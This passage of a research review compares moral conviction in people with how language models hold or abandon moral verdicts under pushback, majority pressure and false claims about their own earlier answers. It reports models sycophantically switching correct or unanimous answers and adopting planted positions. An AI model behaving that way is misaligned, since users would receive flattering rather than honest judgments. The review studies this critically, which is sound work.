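*Making It Moral* (Luttrell, 2016) describes experiments in which researchers persuaded randomly chosen people that an attitude they already held had a moral basis. Random assignment should make the two groups about equal in knowledge of the issue, past arguments, stubbornness and existing attitude strength, so the researchers can attribute a later difference in resistance to what they told people. Control variables can't give the same assurance, because people may differ in ways that nobody measured.

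In the first experiment, 138 undergraduates read about a fictitious plan to make final-year students pass comprehensive exams before graduating, then wrote down their thoughts. Some then reflected on how those thoughts related to their core moral beliefs or to the value of equality. Others received the results of a computer analysis, which supposedly showed that their thoughts reflected moral concerns or the value of tradition. The researchers had chosen these results in advance.

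The moral label did not make students like the plan any more or less. But the opinions of students who received it more closely matched their willingness to sign a petition, join a public list of supporters and vote for the plan. The comparison is slightly awkward because equality is itself a moral value for many people, as Sonia Chopra, a litigation consultant, pointed out in a published response to Luttrell's article. She said the same of tradition. If she is right, the experiment compared an explicit moral label with a less explicit one, which would tend to hide an effect.

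The other two experiments tested resistance. In one, 73 undergraduates wrote their thoughts about recycling and were told that the computer analysis showed these reflected either moral beliefs or practical concerns. They then read an essay against recycling. Those told their views were moral changed their attitudes less. The essay's practical arguments may have better suited people who thought their attitudes were practical, so Luttrell's team repeated the experiment with 100 adults recruited online and an essay that made both moral and practical arguments. Those told their views were moral again changed their attitudes less.

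According to Luttrell and Togans, the label increased resistance without necessarily affecting certainty or importance. This is better evidence for a separate effect than the regression in the torture experiment, because the two groups differed in what they had learned about the basis of their attitude, not in how strongly they had felt beforehand. It also suggests that a moral position can become harder to change even if people didn't reason their way to it.

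The experiments used small samples. Neither recycling experiment included people who received no label, so the practical label may have weakened attitudes while the moral label did nothing. Richard Petty, one of the researchers, said in Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) that the moral label would strengthen nearly any belief, but the team had tested it on an invented exam policy and on recycling, which almost everyone already favoured. A label given minutes before an essay may also have little in common with a conviction held for twenty years.

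Most importantly for conformity, participants responded to a written essay, not a group. A direct test would give people a moral label, a practical label or no label, and then show some of them that most of their peers disagree. If people given the moral label moved less toward their peers than people given no label, that would show that conviction plays a causal role in resisting a majority.

### Making attitudes more or less moral

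Other researchers have tried to change moral conviction more deeply than a label can. In a study that Skitka and colleagues describe, Wisneski and Skitka showed people disgusting pictures related to abortion, unrelated disgusting pictures (such as overflowing toilets), or pictures of office furniture. Moral conviction about abortion increased only after the abortion-related pictures, and only when people saw them for long enough to recognise them, so general disgust was not enough to increase it.

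Matthew Feinberg and colleagues followed students through a course that emphasised animal welfare, and in two other studies showed adults a series of videos about animals suffering in meat production. Many participants came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue as their disgust and guilt grew and they connected it with moral beliefs they already had. Some came to see it as less of a moral issue. Skitka and colleagues suggest that abortion is easier to moralise than eating meat because most people already know that others see abortion as a moral issue, while many treat eating meat as a matter of taste.

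The largest of these experiments, reported in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022), gave American adults messages against crime-surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms. The three experiments had 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people, but the moral ones strengthened the moral basis of their attitudes and made them less willing to compromise, while the non-moral ones weakened that moral basis.

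Two messages pushed people to the same side while moving moral conviction in opposite directions, which is good evidence that conviction can change separately from the direction of an attitude. It is less clear that conviction then reduced compromise. A moral message contains different arguments and stirs different emotions from a practical one, and either difference could have reduced compromise even if conviction had no effect. The labelling experiments avoid this problem by leaving people's own thoughts unchanged.

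Luttrell and Teeny plan to test whether moral reframing changes environmental attitudes, using a sample of different messages. Their 2025 study is a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan in principle before seeing the results. When an experiment uses only one essay of each kind, researchers can't easily tell whether people responded to moral arguments in general or to the particular examples in that essay.

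### Moral arguments against moralised attitudes

In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty tested whether a moral basis protects an attitude against every kind of argument. They measured how much people based their attitude on moral concerns, then gave them a moral or a non-moral message against it. For example, the moral message against recycling programmes called supporting them a serious wrong and described animals dying from fumes, while the non-moral message discussed costs and traffic.

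People who saw recycling as a moral matter found the moral message more persuasive than the practical one, while the practical message worked better for those who did not. Luttrell reports the same pattern for a legalisation issue, where moral arguments were no better than pragmatic ones, and sometimes worse, for people who had not based their opinion on morality. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the moral messages were just better written.

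According to Luttrell and Togans, people with more moralised attitudes resisted practical arguments more than others, but were no more resistant to moral ones. Skitka and colleagues cite two other lines of research with similar results, in which moralised attitudes shifted more readily in response to arguments about rules and duties, and to messages that aroused anger or disgust against the person's existing position.

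The evidence is not entirely consistent. The essay in Luttrell's third labelling experiment included moral arguments, yet the moral label still increased resistance. One possible reason is that the essay's practical arguments had little effect on people who thought their attitudes were moral, so only the moral half persuaded them. Another is that someone who has just learned that an attitude is moral may respond differently from someone who has long seen it that way. In 2019, Brannon and colleagues found no relationship between moral conviction and resistance to persuasion across several topics.

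#### Headcounts and reasons

These studies of persuasion concern a different kind of pressure from the conformity experiments, because people can examine an argument for themselves. In the torture experiment and in Hornsey's studies, students learned what others thought but saw no arguments for it.

Resistance to group pressure does not imply resistance to moral argument. A woman who opposes torture might ignore four strangers' support for it, yet reconsider if one of them argued that refusing to use it would betray a duty to the people a bomb is about to kill. She might reject that argument too, but unlike the strangers' mere support for torture, it addresses the basis of her view. If such an argument can move her, her resistance to the group is not simply closed-mindedness.

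The number of people who hold a view is some evidence for it, because a large majority may have reasons that someone who disagrees has not considered. The account of moral conviction predicts that people will give this possibility less weight when they hold a view as a moral imperative, but it need not predict that they will ignore the reasons when they hear them. Researchers have rarely compared pressure from numbers with pressure from moral reasons in the same people, so the idea that conviction protects people against the first but leaves them open to the second combines results from separate experiments on different issues.

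### Three predictions that separate conviction from strength

To distinguish a moral conviction from a merely strong attitude, researchers should compare verdicts that match in certainty, importance and extremity. They also need to know how often each verdict changes when nothing relevant has happened. The following predictions concern respondents' answers, not their descriptions of their feelings, so researchers can test them on people or language models.

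1. A respondent with a moral conviction will keep the verdict when an authority reverses its rule. Researchers can present the same act as forbidden by law, then as permitted, and ask each time whether it is wrong. A strong attitude that rests on convention should change with the rule.

2. The respondent will apply the verdict to everyone. Researchers can ask about the same act when a stranger does it, and when it takes place in a society where nearly everyone accepts it. Someone with a strong preference will refuse to eat insects anywhere, but will not think that people in another country are wrong to eat them.

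3. The respondent will move more for a moral argument than for a practical argument or a headcount on the same side. Researchers should first check that the two arguments are about equally persuasive to respondents who hold the same view without moral conviction. If the attitude is merely strong, it should resist all three kinds of pressure to a similar degree.

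## Certainty and resistance in models' moral verdicts

Certainty explains much, but not all, of why language models keep their moral verdicts under pushback. A model is certain of a verdict when it gives the same answer nearly every time. If certainty explained all of a model's firmness, there would be no need to look for anything like conviction. In recent experiments, most models gave up their moral verdicts far more often when their own answers were close to evenly split. But some also abandoned verdicts they had given every time, and Claude Opus 5 did not give way to pushback even on the verdicts it was least certain of.

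Most of this evidence comes from Huang and Zhang, who measured certainty and applied pushback to the same models. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that models yield readily on moral questions even when confident. Its results are harder to interpret because the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels no more often than random guesses would have.

### Replaying one answer with and without pushback

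Huang and Zhang take advantage of the fact that a model carries no memory from one request to the next. They can store one of its answers, put it into a fresh conversation, and vary only what the user writes next. Each measurement has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a question 21 times and note which verdict it gives more often.
2. They copy the first answer that gave this verdict into a new conversation, word for word, as the model's reply.
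3. They add a user's message containing one line of pushback and a request for a final answer.
4. They send the same conversation again with that line deleted and nothing else changed.

The effect of the pushback is the share of verdicts that change with it minus the share that change without it, averaged over all the questions. Psychologists need separate participants for this comparison because they can't return a person to the moment before a group spoke.

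The researchers wrote nine lines. Three state the opposite verdict with increasing confidence, and one agrees with the model. The other five dispute the answer without naming a verdict and range from "Are you sure?" to "You are so stupid."

The 240 accounts of everyday conduct come from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 moral examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They meant the examples to be clear-cut, so they threw out scenarios on which raters disagreed and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The replays therefore provide little evidence about the issues on which people most often have strong convictions.

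### Verdicts near a model's own boundary

A model's boundary is the point at which it is equally likely to give either verdict. Huang and Zhang measure closeness to the boundary with a score, u, which they call boundary proximity. It is 0 when all 21 answers agree and approaches 1 as they near an even split. If 17 answers are "acceptable" and 4 are "wrong", the share of "acceptable" is about 0.81, so u = 1 − |2 × 0.81 − 1|, or about 0.38. With three dissenting answers, u would be about 0.29. The researchers count a verdict as near the boundary when u is at least 0.35, which requires at least four dissenting answers.

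Pushback had a much larger effect near the boundary than on verdicts with a u of 0. The difference was 39.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 34.8 to 44.8) when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and 36.5 points when the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right". These figures pool ten models and exclude GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later.

Nine of the ten models showed this pattern for both kinds of pushback. The exception, Claude Opus 5, did not change its verdict after pushback at any level of certainty. GPT-6 Astra was almost as firm, changing its usual verdict twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?"

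A fairly confident opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points overall. The increase was 91.7 points on the ten accounts near its boundary, where it gave up nearly all of its verdicts, and 17.5 points on its unanimous verdicts. The unanimous verdicts still accounted for about 60% of the overall effect because there were so many of them.

Models tended to agree on which accounts were more clearly acceptable or wrong, but the sets of accounts near each model's boundary overlapped only weakly. This suggests that the pattern depends on each model's own uncertainty and not just on a few badly worded accounts.

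#### Why certainty would matter

Most of this pattern can arise without certainty playing any special protective role. Suppose a line of pushback always lowers the log-odds of a verdict, ln(p / (1 − p)) where p is its probability, by the same amount, say 2. A verdict with a probability of 0.81 has log-odds of 1.45, which fall to −0.55. Its probability is then 0.37, a drop of 44 percentage points. A verdict with a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, which fall to 2.60, so its probability drops by only 6 percentage points, to 0.93.

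On this picture, a certain verdict is harder to change because it starts further from the point where the model would switch. The model need not weigh and reject the objection, or treat the verdict as special. The picture is too simple, since the model's earlier answer is also in the conversation and makes it more likely to repeat the verdict. Still, it shows that a difference in resistance between certain and uncertain verdicts is weak evidence of conviction.

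#### Yielding on answers that never varied

The effect on Sonnet 5's unanimous verdicts may include some hidden uncertainty, because 21 identical answers can't rule out an occasional different one.

Larger samples reduce this problem. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times. The multiple-choice questions covered medicine, economics and business, not morality. After a model answered, the user offered a randomly selected wrong option and asked for a final decision. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average.

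| Subject | Switched when all earlier answers agreed | Switched when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

A model that gives the same answer a hundred times would probably give a different one no more than 3% of the time, yet models still switched on many of these questions. The strength of the pattern also varied widely. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the questions it was certain of and 77% of the others. On business, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time in both cases. Guo and colleagues did not test what happened when the user asked again without suggesting anything, so some of the switching may not have been caused by the suggestion.

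They call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and compare it with normative influence in people. They compare switching under uncertainty with informational influence. The data don't fully support the first comparison. A model that gives the same answer 100 times can still be wrong, so a user's suggestion can be useful evidence even then. A switch also doesn't show that the model was responding to anything like a wish for approval.

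A consistent verdict can also depend on the point of view from which a story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on dilemmas from Reddit. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the researchers changed the point of view.

### Opinions and bare challenges

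Certainty predicts which verdicts a model will give up better than it predicts which models are easy to move. Which models move most easily depends heavily on what the user writes. Huang and Zhang ranked their models by how far each user message moved them. The rankings were similar across the three opposing opinions, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across the three civil challenges, at 0.88. But the rankings for opinions were almost unrelated to those for challenges, with an average correlation of −0.01.

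A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 more than the other models, but the challenge "I don't think your answer is right" moved them by less than 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more after the challenge (21.7 points) than after the opinion (13.1 points). These differences are odd because the only possible verdicts were "acceptable" and "wrong". Rejecting one implies the other, so the opinion and the challenge have nearly the same logical content.

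A user's opinion gives the model a verdict to repeat, while a challenge leaves the model to produce its own. The opinion also comes with a stated degree of confidence, which affected the models differently. As the user went from hesitant to fairly confident to certain, the opinion's effect on Sonnet 5 rose from 18.5 to 25.8 to 31.2 points, while its effect on Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.6 to 14.4 to 10.8. GPT-5 mini moved most at the middle level. Only Sonnet 5 clearly moved more at both steps, as one would expect if models treated a user's opinion as evidence. The experiment did not vary the named verdict and the stated confidence separately, so it can't show which of them makes the rankings differ.

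Two models can also have the same flip rate for different reasons, one because it checks its answer and the other because it simply adopts the user's. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems in which two counters change over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70 to 91% after most of the civil lines. Most of the latter replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any working, and a fairly confident user made it abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. Opinions as well as challenges prompted Sonnet 4.6 to recalculate, so this does not directly explain the moral rankings.

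The gap between opinions and challenges depends partly on the answer format. It reappeared with 80 new accounts and reworded lines. But when models had to answer yes or no instead of writing a short reply, the correlation between the two rankings rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how the researchers handled a drift toward "no" under pressure. Exact wording also mattered, especially for challenges. Sonnet 5's result differed by 20 points with an earlier version of the mild challenge.

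Asking "Are you sure?" had little effect on these models, averaging no more than 3 points. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which the same question changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. The earlier experiment did not subtract changes that would have happened anyway, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

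### A model's own reasons

A verdict might be firmer if the model has given reasons for it. Huang and Zhang tested this by replacing the stored answer with either a bare verdict or the same verdict with a rationale that the model had written. Across nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of a fairly confident opinion by only 3.1 points. In the five models that the opinion moved by more than 5 points when the verdict was bare, the reduction was 6.3 points.

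Little of even this small protection came from the argument itself. Filler text of the same length, which stated that the model had thought carefully but gave no reasons, provided much of the same benefit. The argument clearly added protection only for Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 4.6, a rationale made the verdict slightly easier to change.

A written reason does more to make a model repeat its verdict than to protect that verdict from pushback. In a test without objections, the researchers took accounts on which a model sometimes gave its less usual verdict and wrote that verdict into the conversation. A fresh answer would have been the usual verdict 79% of the time. The model gave its usual verdict about 42% of the time after the less usual verdict alone, and about 31% of the time when that verdict came with a rationale.

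### Equal yielding to helpful and misleading cues

Kim and Flanigan asked whether models resist bad pressure more than good pressure. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Most were much older than Huang and Zhang's models. The models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with options A and B. The moral questions came from four parts of ETHICS: commonsense morality, justice, duties and virtues.

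The researchers then asked each question again with a note placed before it. The note claimed that experts or most respondents favoured one of the options, without giving a reason. If a model had first chosen the option that matched the benchmark's label, a note for the other option was misleading. If it had first chosen the other option, a note for the labelled one was helpful. They divided the rate of helpful changes by the rate of harmful ones:

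A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

A ratio above 1 means a model follows helpful cues more readily than misleading ones. On factual questions, the models made 40.2% of the possible helpful changes and 31.8% of the harmful ones, and their ratios averaged 1.58. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, and the ratios averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad, an inability they call directional blindness.

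The average ratio for the factual questions depends on a few models. GPT-4o had a ratio of 3.26, but three of the nine models had ratios below 1, and the median was 1.32. The difference from the moral questions only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

#### What labels at chance would produce

The larger problem is that the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, and even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%. Kim and Flanigan take this as a sign that models have a weaker basis for filtering pressure on moral questions, but it also undermines the ratio.

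Suppose a model has answered A to 1,000 questions, and the labels are unrelated to its answers. About half the labels will be A and half B. A note in favour of B counts as misleading where the label is A and helpful where it is B, but the questions are otherwise split at random. The model will yield at about the same rate in both halves, however well or badly it handles moral pressure. Unrelated labels would therefore produce a ratio close to 1.

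The factual results may not require a special ability to judge pressure either. For example, a model might yield on 20% of its confident answers and 60% of its unsure ones. If 80% of its correct answers are confident, it gives up 28% of them (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%). If only 40% of its wrong answers are confident, it gives up 44% of those. The ratio of wrong to correct answers given up, as rates, is 1.57, even though the model only yields more when it is unsure. If it were equally confident in its correct and wrong answers, the ratio would be 1. A model can therefore look selective wherever its certainty tracks the benchmark's labels, which can't happen when those labels are unrelated to the answers.

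#### Why a chance score is surprising

Models have also done well on ETHICS and similar questions in other studies. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023), GPT-4 got 95% of short commonsense items, 96% of justice items and 92.5% of duty items right, in samples of 50 to 100 examples or sets of examples. On Japanese commonsense items in *JETHICS* (2025), GPT-4o scored 94.3% and GPT-4o mini 91.4%. Both are among Kim and Flanigan's nine models.

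In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a method that works without human labels brought the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models to 86% on commonsense items and about 80% on duties and justice. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues collected new human judgments on 500 selected items from the ETHICS benchmark. Three leading models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of these items but often gave different reasons than people did.

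Kim and Flanigan's published counts imply that at least seven of the nine models in their experiment gave the same answer to 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions. If the models had simply been guessing at random, they would have agreed that closely on about 360. Yet even on the questions where the models agreed, their answers matched the labels only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for factual questions.

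Something other than the intended moral question therefore seems to have affected the answers or the scoring. The models may have shared a preference for one letter, the instruction to choose "the most appropriate option" may not have made clear what they were judging, or the researchers may have mismatched the labels and options when converting the items. The published results don't show which of these happened. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar oddity. One model scored 49.7% on duties and 50.1% on justice under every setting tested, while its scores on the other parts of ETHICS moved. That would happen if it gave the same answer to every item in those two parts.

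Wording alone can also change scores substantially. GPT-4's score on short commonsense items fell from 95% to 78% when Rodionov and colleagues asked whether the narrator had done the right thing instead of whether the action was ethically acceptable.

None of this shows that models can distinguish helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure. A fairer test would start with a format in which their answers match most of the labels, then compare the two kinds of pressure on answers of equal certainty. Without matching for certainty, a model would look selective simply because its few wrong answers were mostly uncertain and therefore easier to change.

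#### Confident moral answers

One of Kim and Flanigan's findings depends less on the labels. For the seven models that provided probabilities, they sorted first answers by the probability the model had given each one and measured how often a misleading note changed the answer.

| Probability of the first answer | Factual answers changed | Moral answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
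| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Models were more likely to keep a factual answer when they were more confident in it, but this was not true of moral answers. They changed their most confident moral answers about twice as often as their most confident factual ones. If this held generally, it would contradict Huang and Zhang, who found that certainty strongly predicted resistance on moral accounts.

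The two experiments could conflict because Kim and Flanigan pooled all seven models, while Huang and Zhang compared certain and uncertain verdicts within each model. With pooling, each row may contain a different mix of models. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, changed 11.5% of its moral answers after a strong misleading note, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o mini. If most of the low-confidence moral answers came from models that rarely changed their answers, those answers would look more resistant in the pooled results even if low confidence made every individual model easier to sway.

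The probabilities may also measure confidence in an answer letter rather than in a moral judgment, which would fit the chance-level scores. A note naming the other letter could easily override such a preference. The note also came before the question, and the model had given no earlier answer that it would have to reverse. Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory, and the gap at high confidence was not statistically significant when they compared models (p = 0.078).

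They also showed that changing only the instructions can substantially change how much models yield. Telling models to evaluate questions independently of outside consensus cut harmful changes on moral questions from 37.1% to 16.3%, while asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer raised them to 50.7%. In most of the moral examples the researchers classified, the note appeared in the reasoning. Helpful changes rose and fell by similar amounts, as they would if the labels were unrelated to the answers.

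### Differences that certainty does not explain

Models that are equally consistent can differ greatly in firmness. A fairly confident opinion reversed some of Claude Sonnet 5's unanimous verdicts and essentially none of Claude Opus 5's. Huang and Zhang also replayed verdicts that each model gave less often and had the user argue for the one it usually gave. This raised the rate at which verdicts changed by 33 to 77 points in nine of the ten models, but had no detectable effect on Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore seems to resist this kind of pushback in general, not only when it is certain of a verdict.

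The same model can also resist an opinion on one task and yield to it on another when its answers are about equally uncertain. Near the boundary, a fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini 60.9 points more on moral accounts than on arithmetic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 64.9 points more. Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, moving about 70 points almost everywhere in arithmetic but only 13 on average across the moral accounts.

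How often models give in to arguments also varies widely by subject. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. On average, seven models gave up 80.8% of their correct answers about moral disputes and 74.1% of those about moral scenarios, compared with 20.9% in elementary mathematics. But the rates were similar in security studies (80.6%) and professional law (74.7%), so the weakness is not unique to morality. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong arguments are easier to build where answers depend on interpretation. Certainty also played some part, since models were more likely to change answers that they had first worded with more hedging.

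Other influences could account for part of what remains. Wang and Koch found that how much a model moves also depends on how far the user's view is from its own, and Huang and Cai identified stages of training as a source of differences in yielding. Neither consistency nor a high probability shows the basis for a verdict. A model may answer 21 times out of 21 that rinsing a wound is acceptable simply because the case is easy.

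The most informative way to study conviction is therefore to compare verdicts that the same model gives every time. Sonnet 5 had about 210 of these. Researchers would need to collect more answers to each question to rule out small differences in certainty, and then find some other property that distinguishes the verdicts that held from those that changed.

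## How distance, extremity and majorities affect models' verdicts

How far a model moves under pressure depends partly on how far the opposing view is from its own, who the view is attributed to and how many others share it. In three experiments, Wang and Koch found that models moved readily toward nearby views but rarely adopted distant ones. When a prompt presented a position as their previous answer, some models adopted it even though they had never held it. When a majority disagreed with them, the stronger models mostly kept their verdict if one peer agreed, but several gave way if nobody did. People show similar patterns, but all of them can occur without moral conviction.

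Wang and Koch tested eight models, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 78 dilemmas concerned trolley cases, scarce resources, punishment, privacy and everyday conduct, and none has an agreed right answer. They compared the probability of each digit on the seven-point scale before and after applying pressure, so they could detect a loss of certainty even when the preferred digit stayed the same.

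One dilemma concerns hospital beds during a pandemic. The model answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means a single young adult should receive care first and 7 means a middle-aged parent of three should. Suppose its most probable answer is 5, a mild preference for the parent.

### Nearby and distant views

In the experiment on distance, the researchers reminded the model that it had answered 5 and added a short argument for another position. One argument for position 1, four points away, was that treating the young adult would probably save more years of life. GPT-4o wrote the arguments for the midpoint and every position on the other side of it.

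The table shows how many percentage points more likely four of the models became to give exactly the answer that the argument recommended.

| Distance | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3.7-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 38.9 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 points | 10.6 | 16.9 | 33.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 points | 0.2 | 4.7 | 15.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 points | 0.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 points | 0.0 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

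Wang and Koch compare this with a 1961 theory that people accept views within a certain range of their own and reject views outside it. To find the edge of that range, they looked for a distance at which the decline changes slope. They located it fairly well in five models, at 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.5 for GPT-5.4, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.3 for Phi-4. They conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views, but only two of these five are new, and the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek-V3.2 also doesn't fit the theory well, because distant arguments moved it more than near ones.

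The decline doesn't seem to occur because arguments for distant positions are weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the persuasiveness of all 546 arguments without being given the distance. Adjusting for these ratings and a few other features of the text changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%.

#### What counts as moving

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 157 trials at a distance of four points or more. Wang and Koch put its probability of moving to the recommended position in these trials at zero, but their measure counts only exact matches, so it misses cases where an argument partly persuades the model and its answer lands in between. Sonnet 4.5's average answer still closed 12% of the gap at these distances, compared with 46% at one or two points. At these rates, in the hospital dilemma, an argument for position 1 would move its average from 5 to about 4.5, and an argument for position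 3 would move it to about 4.1.

Distant arguments moved some models as far as near ones did. Qwen-3.7-Max closed 50% of the gap when the argument was near and 21% when it was far. Because the far gaps were more than twice as wide, it moved roughly one point in both cases. So distance reliably makes a model less likely to reach the position argued for, but it doesn't always make the model move less.

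The midpoint of the scale also complicates the idea of a threshold. A model that starts at 7 reaches neutral after moving three points and changes sides after four, while a model that starts at 5 changes sides after two. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max started at one end of the scale in more than 60% of dilemmas, so their lower rate of adoption at four points may partly reflect a reluctance to change sides, whatever the distance.

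The models in this experiment had to reply with a single digit, so they couldn't reason in writing first. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in to a user and correcting one's own mistake look like a single tendency to change the answer unless the model can finish reasoning. The relationship between distance and movement might therefore be different if the models could write longer answers.

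### Whether the distance effect is specific to moral questions

Wang and Koch repeated the experiment with factual questions and did not find the same decline. They conclude that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgment, but the comparison is too small and too unequal to support this. They wrote 20 questions with two possible answers each and kept the 17 on which all four models they tested gave at least 70% probability to the correct side.

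The models therefore started out favoring the correct answer to every question. Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the wrong answer at any distance, so its results can't show whether movement shrinks as the distance grows. The scale also made little sense for these questions. A person can moderately prefer to treat the parent first, but it is unclear what a 3 would mean as an answer to whether sound travels faster in water than in air. A fairer comparison would use factual estimates that models are unsure of, such as how many patients a new drug will help, so that answers in the middle of the scale are meaningful.

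A study of word choice gives a direct reason to doubt that the effect is specific to morality. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's line experiment for six models more recent than Wang and Koch's. They first asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence. They then asked it to choose between words 100 times on its own and 100 times after reading the answers of supposed other participants, who all gave the word the model chose less often.

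One sentence describes how a student feels on finding trigonometry problems in an exam. On its own, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" when the alternative was "anxiety", "unease" or "excitement". When ten others had chosen the alternative, it followed them 68% of the time for "anxiety", 43% of the time for "unease" and never for "excitement".

The averages across models and sentences follow the same pattern. With ten other participants, the group's answer gained 49 percentage points if it was another word the model often produced itself. If the model had never produced the word, the gain was 30 points when its meaning was close, 24 points when it was somewhat similar, and zero when it was very different. The difference between 30 and 24 points was not statistically significant. With only one other participant, a word the model often produced itself still gained 22 points, and increasing the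 group from five to ten made little difference.

Each sentence contained a clause that narrowed down the missing word, so the distant words may have failed to sway the models because they were plainly wrong in context. Distance and implausibility are difficult to separate in moral dilemmas too, because a view far from the model's own tends to be one it initially gave almost no probability. But models can follow others to close alternatives and ignore remote ones even when no moral question is involved.

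Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer in small, plausible steps. They did not test this, and neither did Wang and Koch, who compared single arguments. If it works, a model that refuses to move from 5 to 1 in response to one argument might still reach 1 by moving through 4, 3 and 2.

### Positions attributed to the model

In their experiment on ownership, Wang and Koch falsely told models that they had already given a particular answer. In the hospital dilemma, a model that preferred 5 would read that its previous answer was 3. It then had to choose a digit and justify it in a sentence or two. The researchers counted it as adopting the planted position if 3 became more probable than 5. They also attributed the same answer to the user or to another AI assistant.

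| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's answer | Another AI assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

No model adopted the user's supposed answer clearly more often than its own supposed answer. A purely sycophantic model should adopt the user's answer more often.

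The effect of ownership is much weaker in the five models at the bottom of the table. In a parallel test of different wordings, they adopted the planted position 12 to 42% of the time when it was presented as their previous answer, and 53 to 97% of the time when they were told to consider it and evaluate it carefully. They may have read the second wording, which is ambiguous, as an instruction to choose that position.

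The researchers then varied the wording on 20 dilemmas to find out what caused the false memory's effect. Across four models, the word "your" mattered and the phrase "Note that" had no clear effect by itself, but this result comes mainly from two of the models. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the position about a third of the time when the sentence contained "your", compared with 10% when a neutral sentence mentioned an earlier response. The wording made little difference for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

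#### Keeping the planted position

When a model had adopted the planted position, the researchers argued for its original one. In the hospital dilemma, they might point out that three children depend on the parent. Qwen-2.5 still favoured the planted position in 86% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%, Phi-4 in 42%, and five other models in 26 to 31%. All but Qwen-2.5 therefore usually returned to their original answer, but in at least a quarter of cases they kept a position they had never chosen.

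Wang and Koch compare this to the way people stick to commitments. However, the prompt with the counterargument also repeated the false claim about the earlier answer, so the model faced the original pressure again. The model also started afresh, with no record of having adopted the position. The result shows that the false claim could outweigh a counterargument, not that the model had become attached to a view. The claim had also already worked in these cases, and the planted position may have seemed more plausible to the model in them than in others. Together, the two rates suggest that Sonnet 4.5 adopted and kept the position in about 9% of all cases.

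Ownership in this sense differs from moral conviction, since the prompt could make some models favour an arbitrary digit by calling it theirs. In the labelling experiments by Luttrell's team, people already held the attitude the researchers called moral, whereas the models' own answers had favoured a different position.

### One model among three peers

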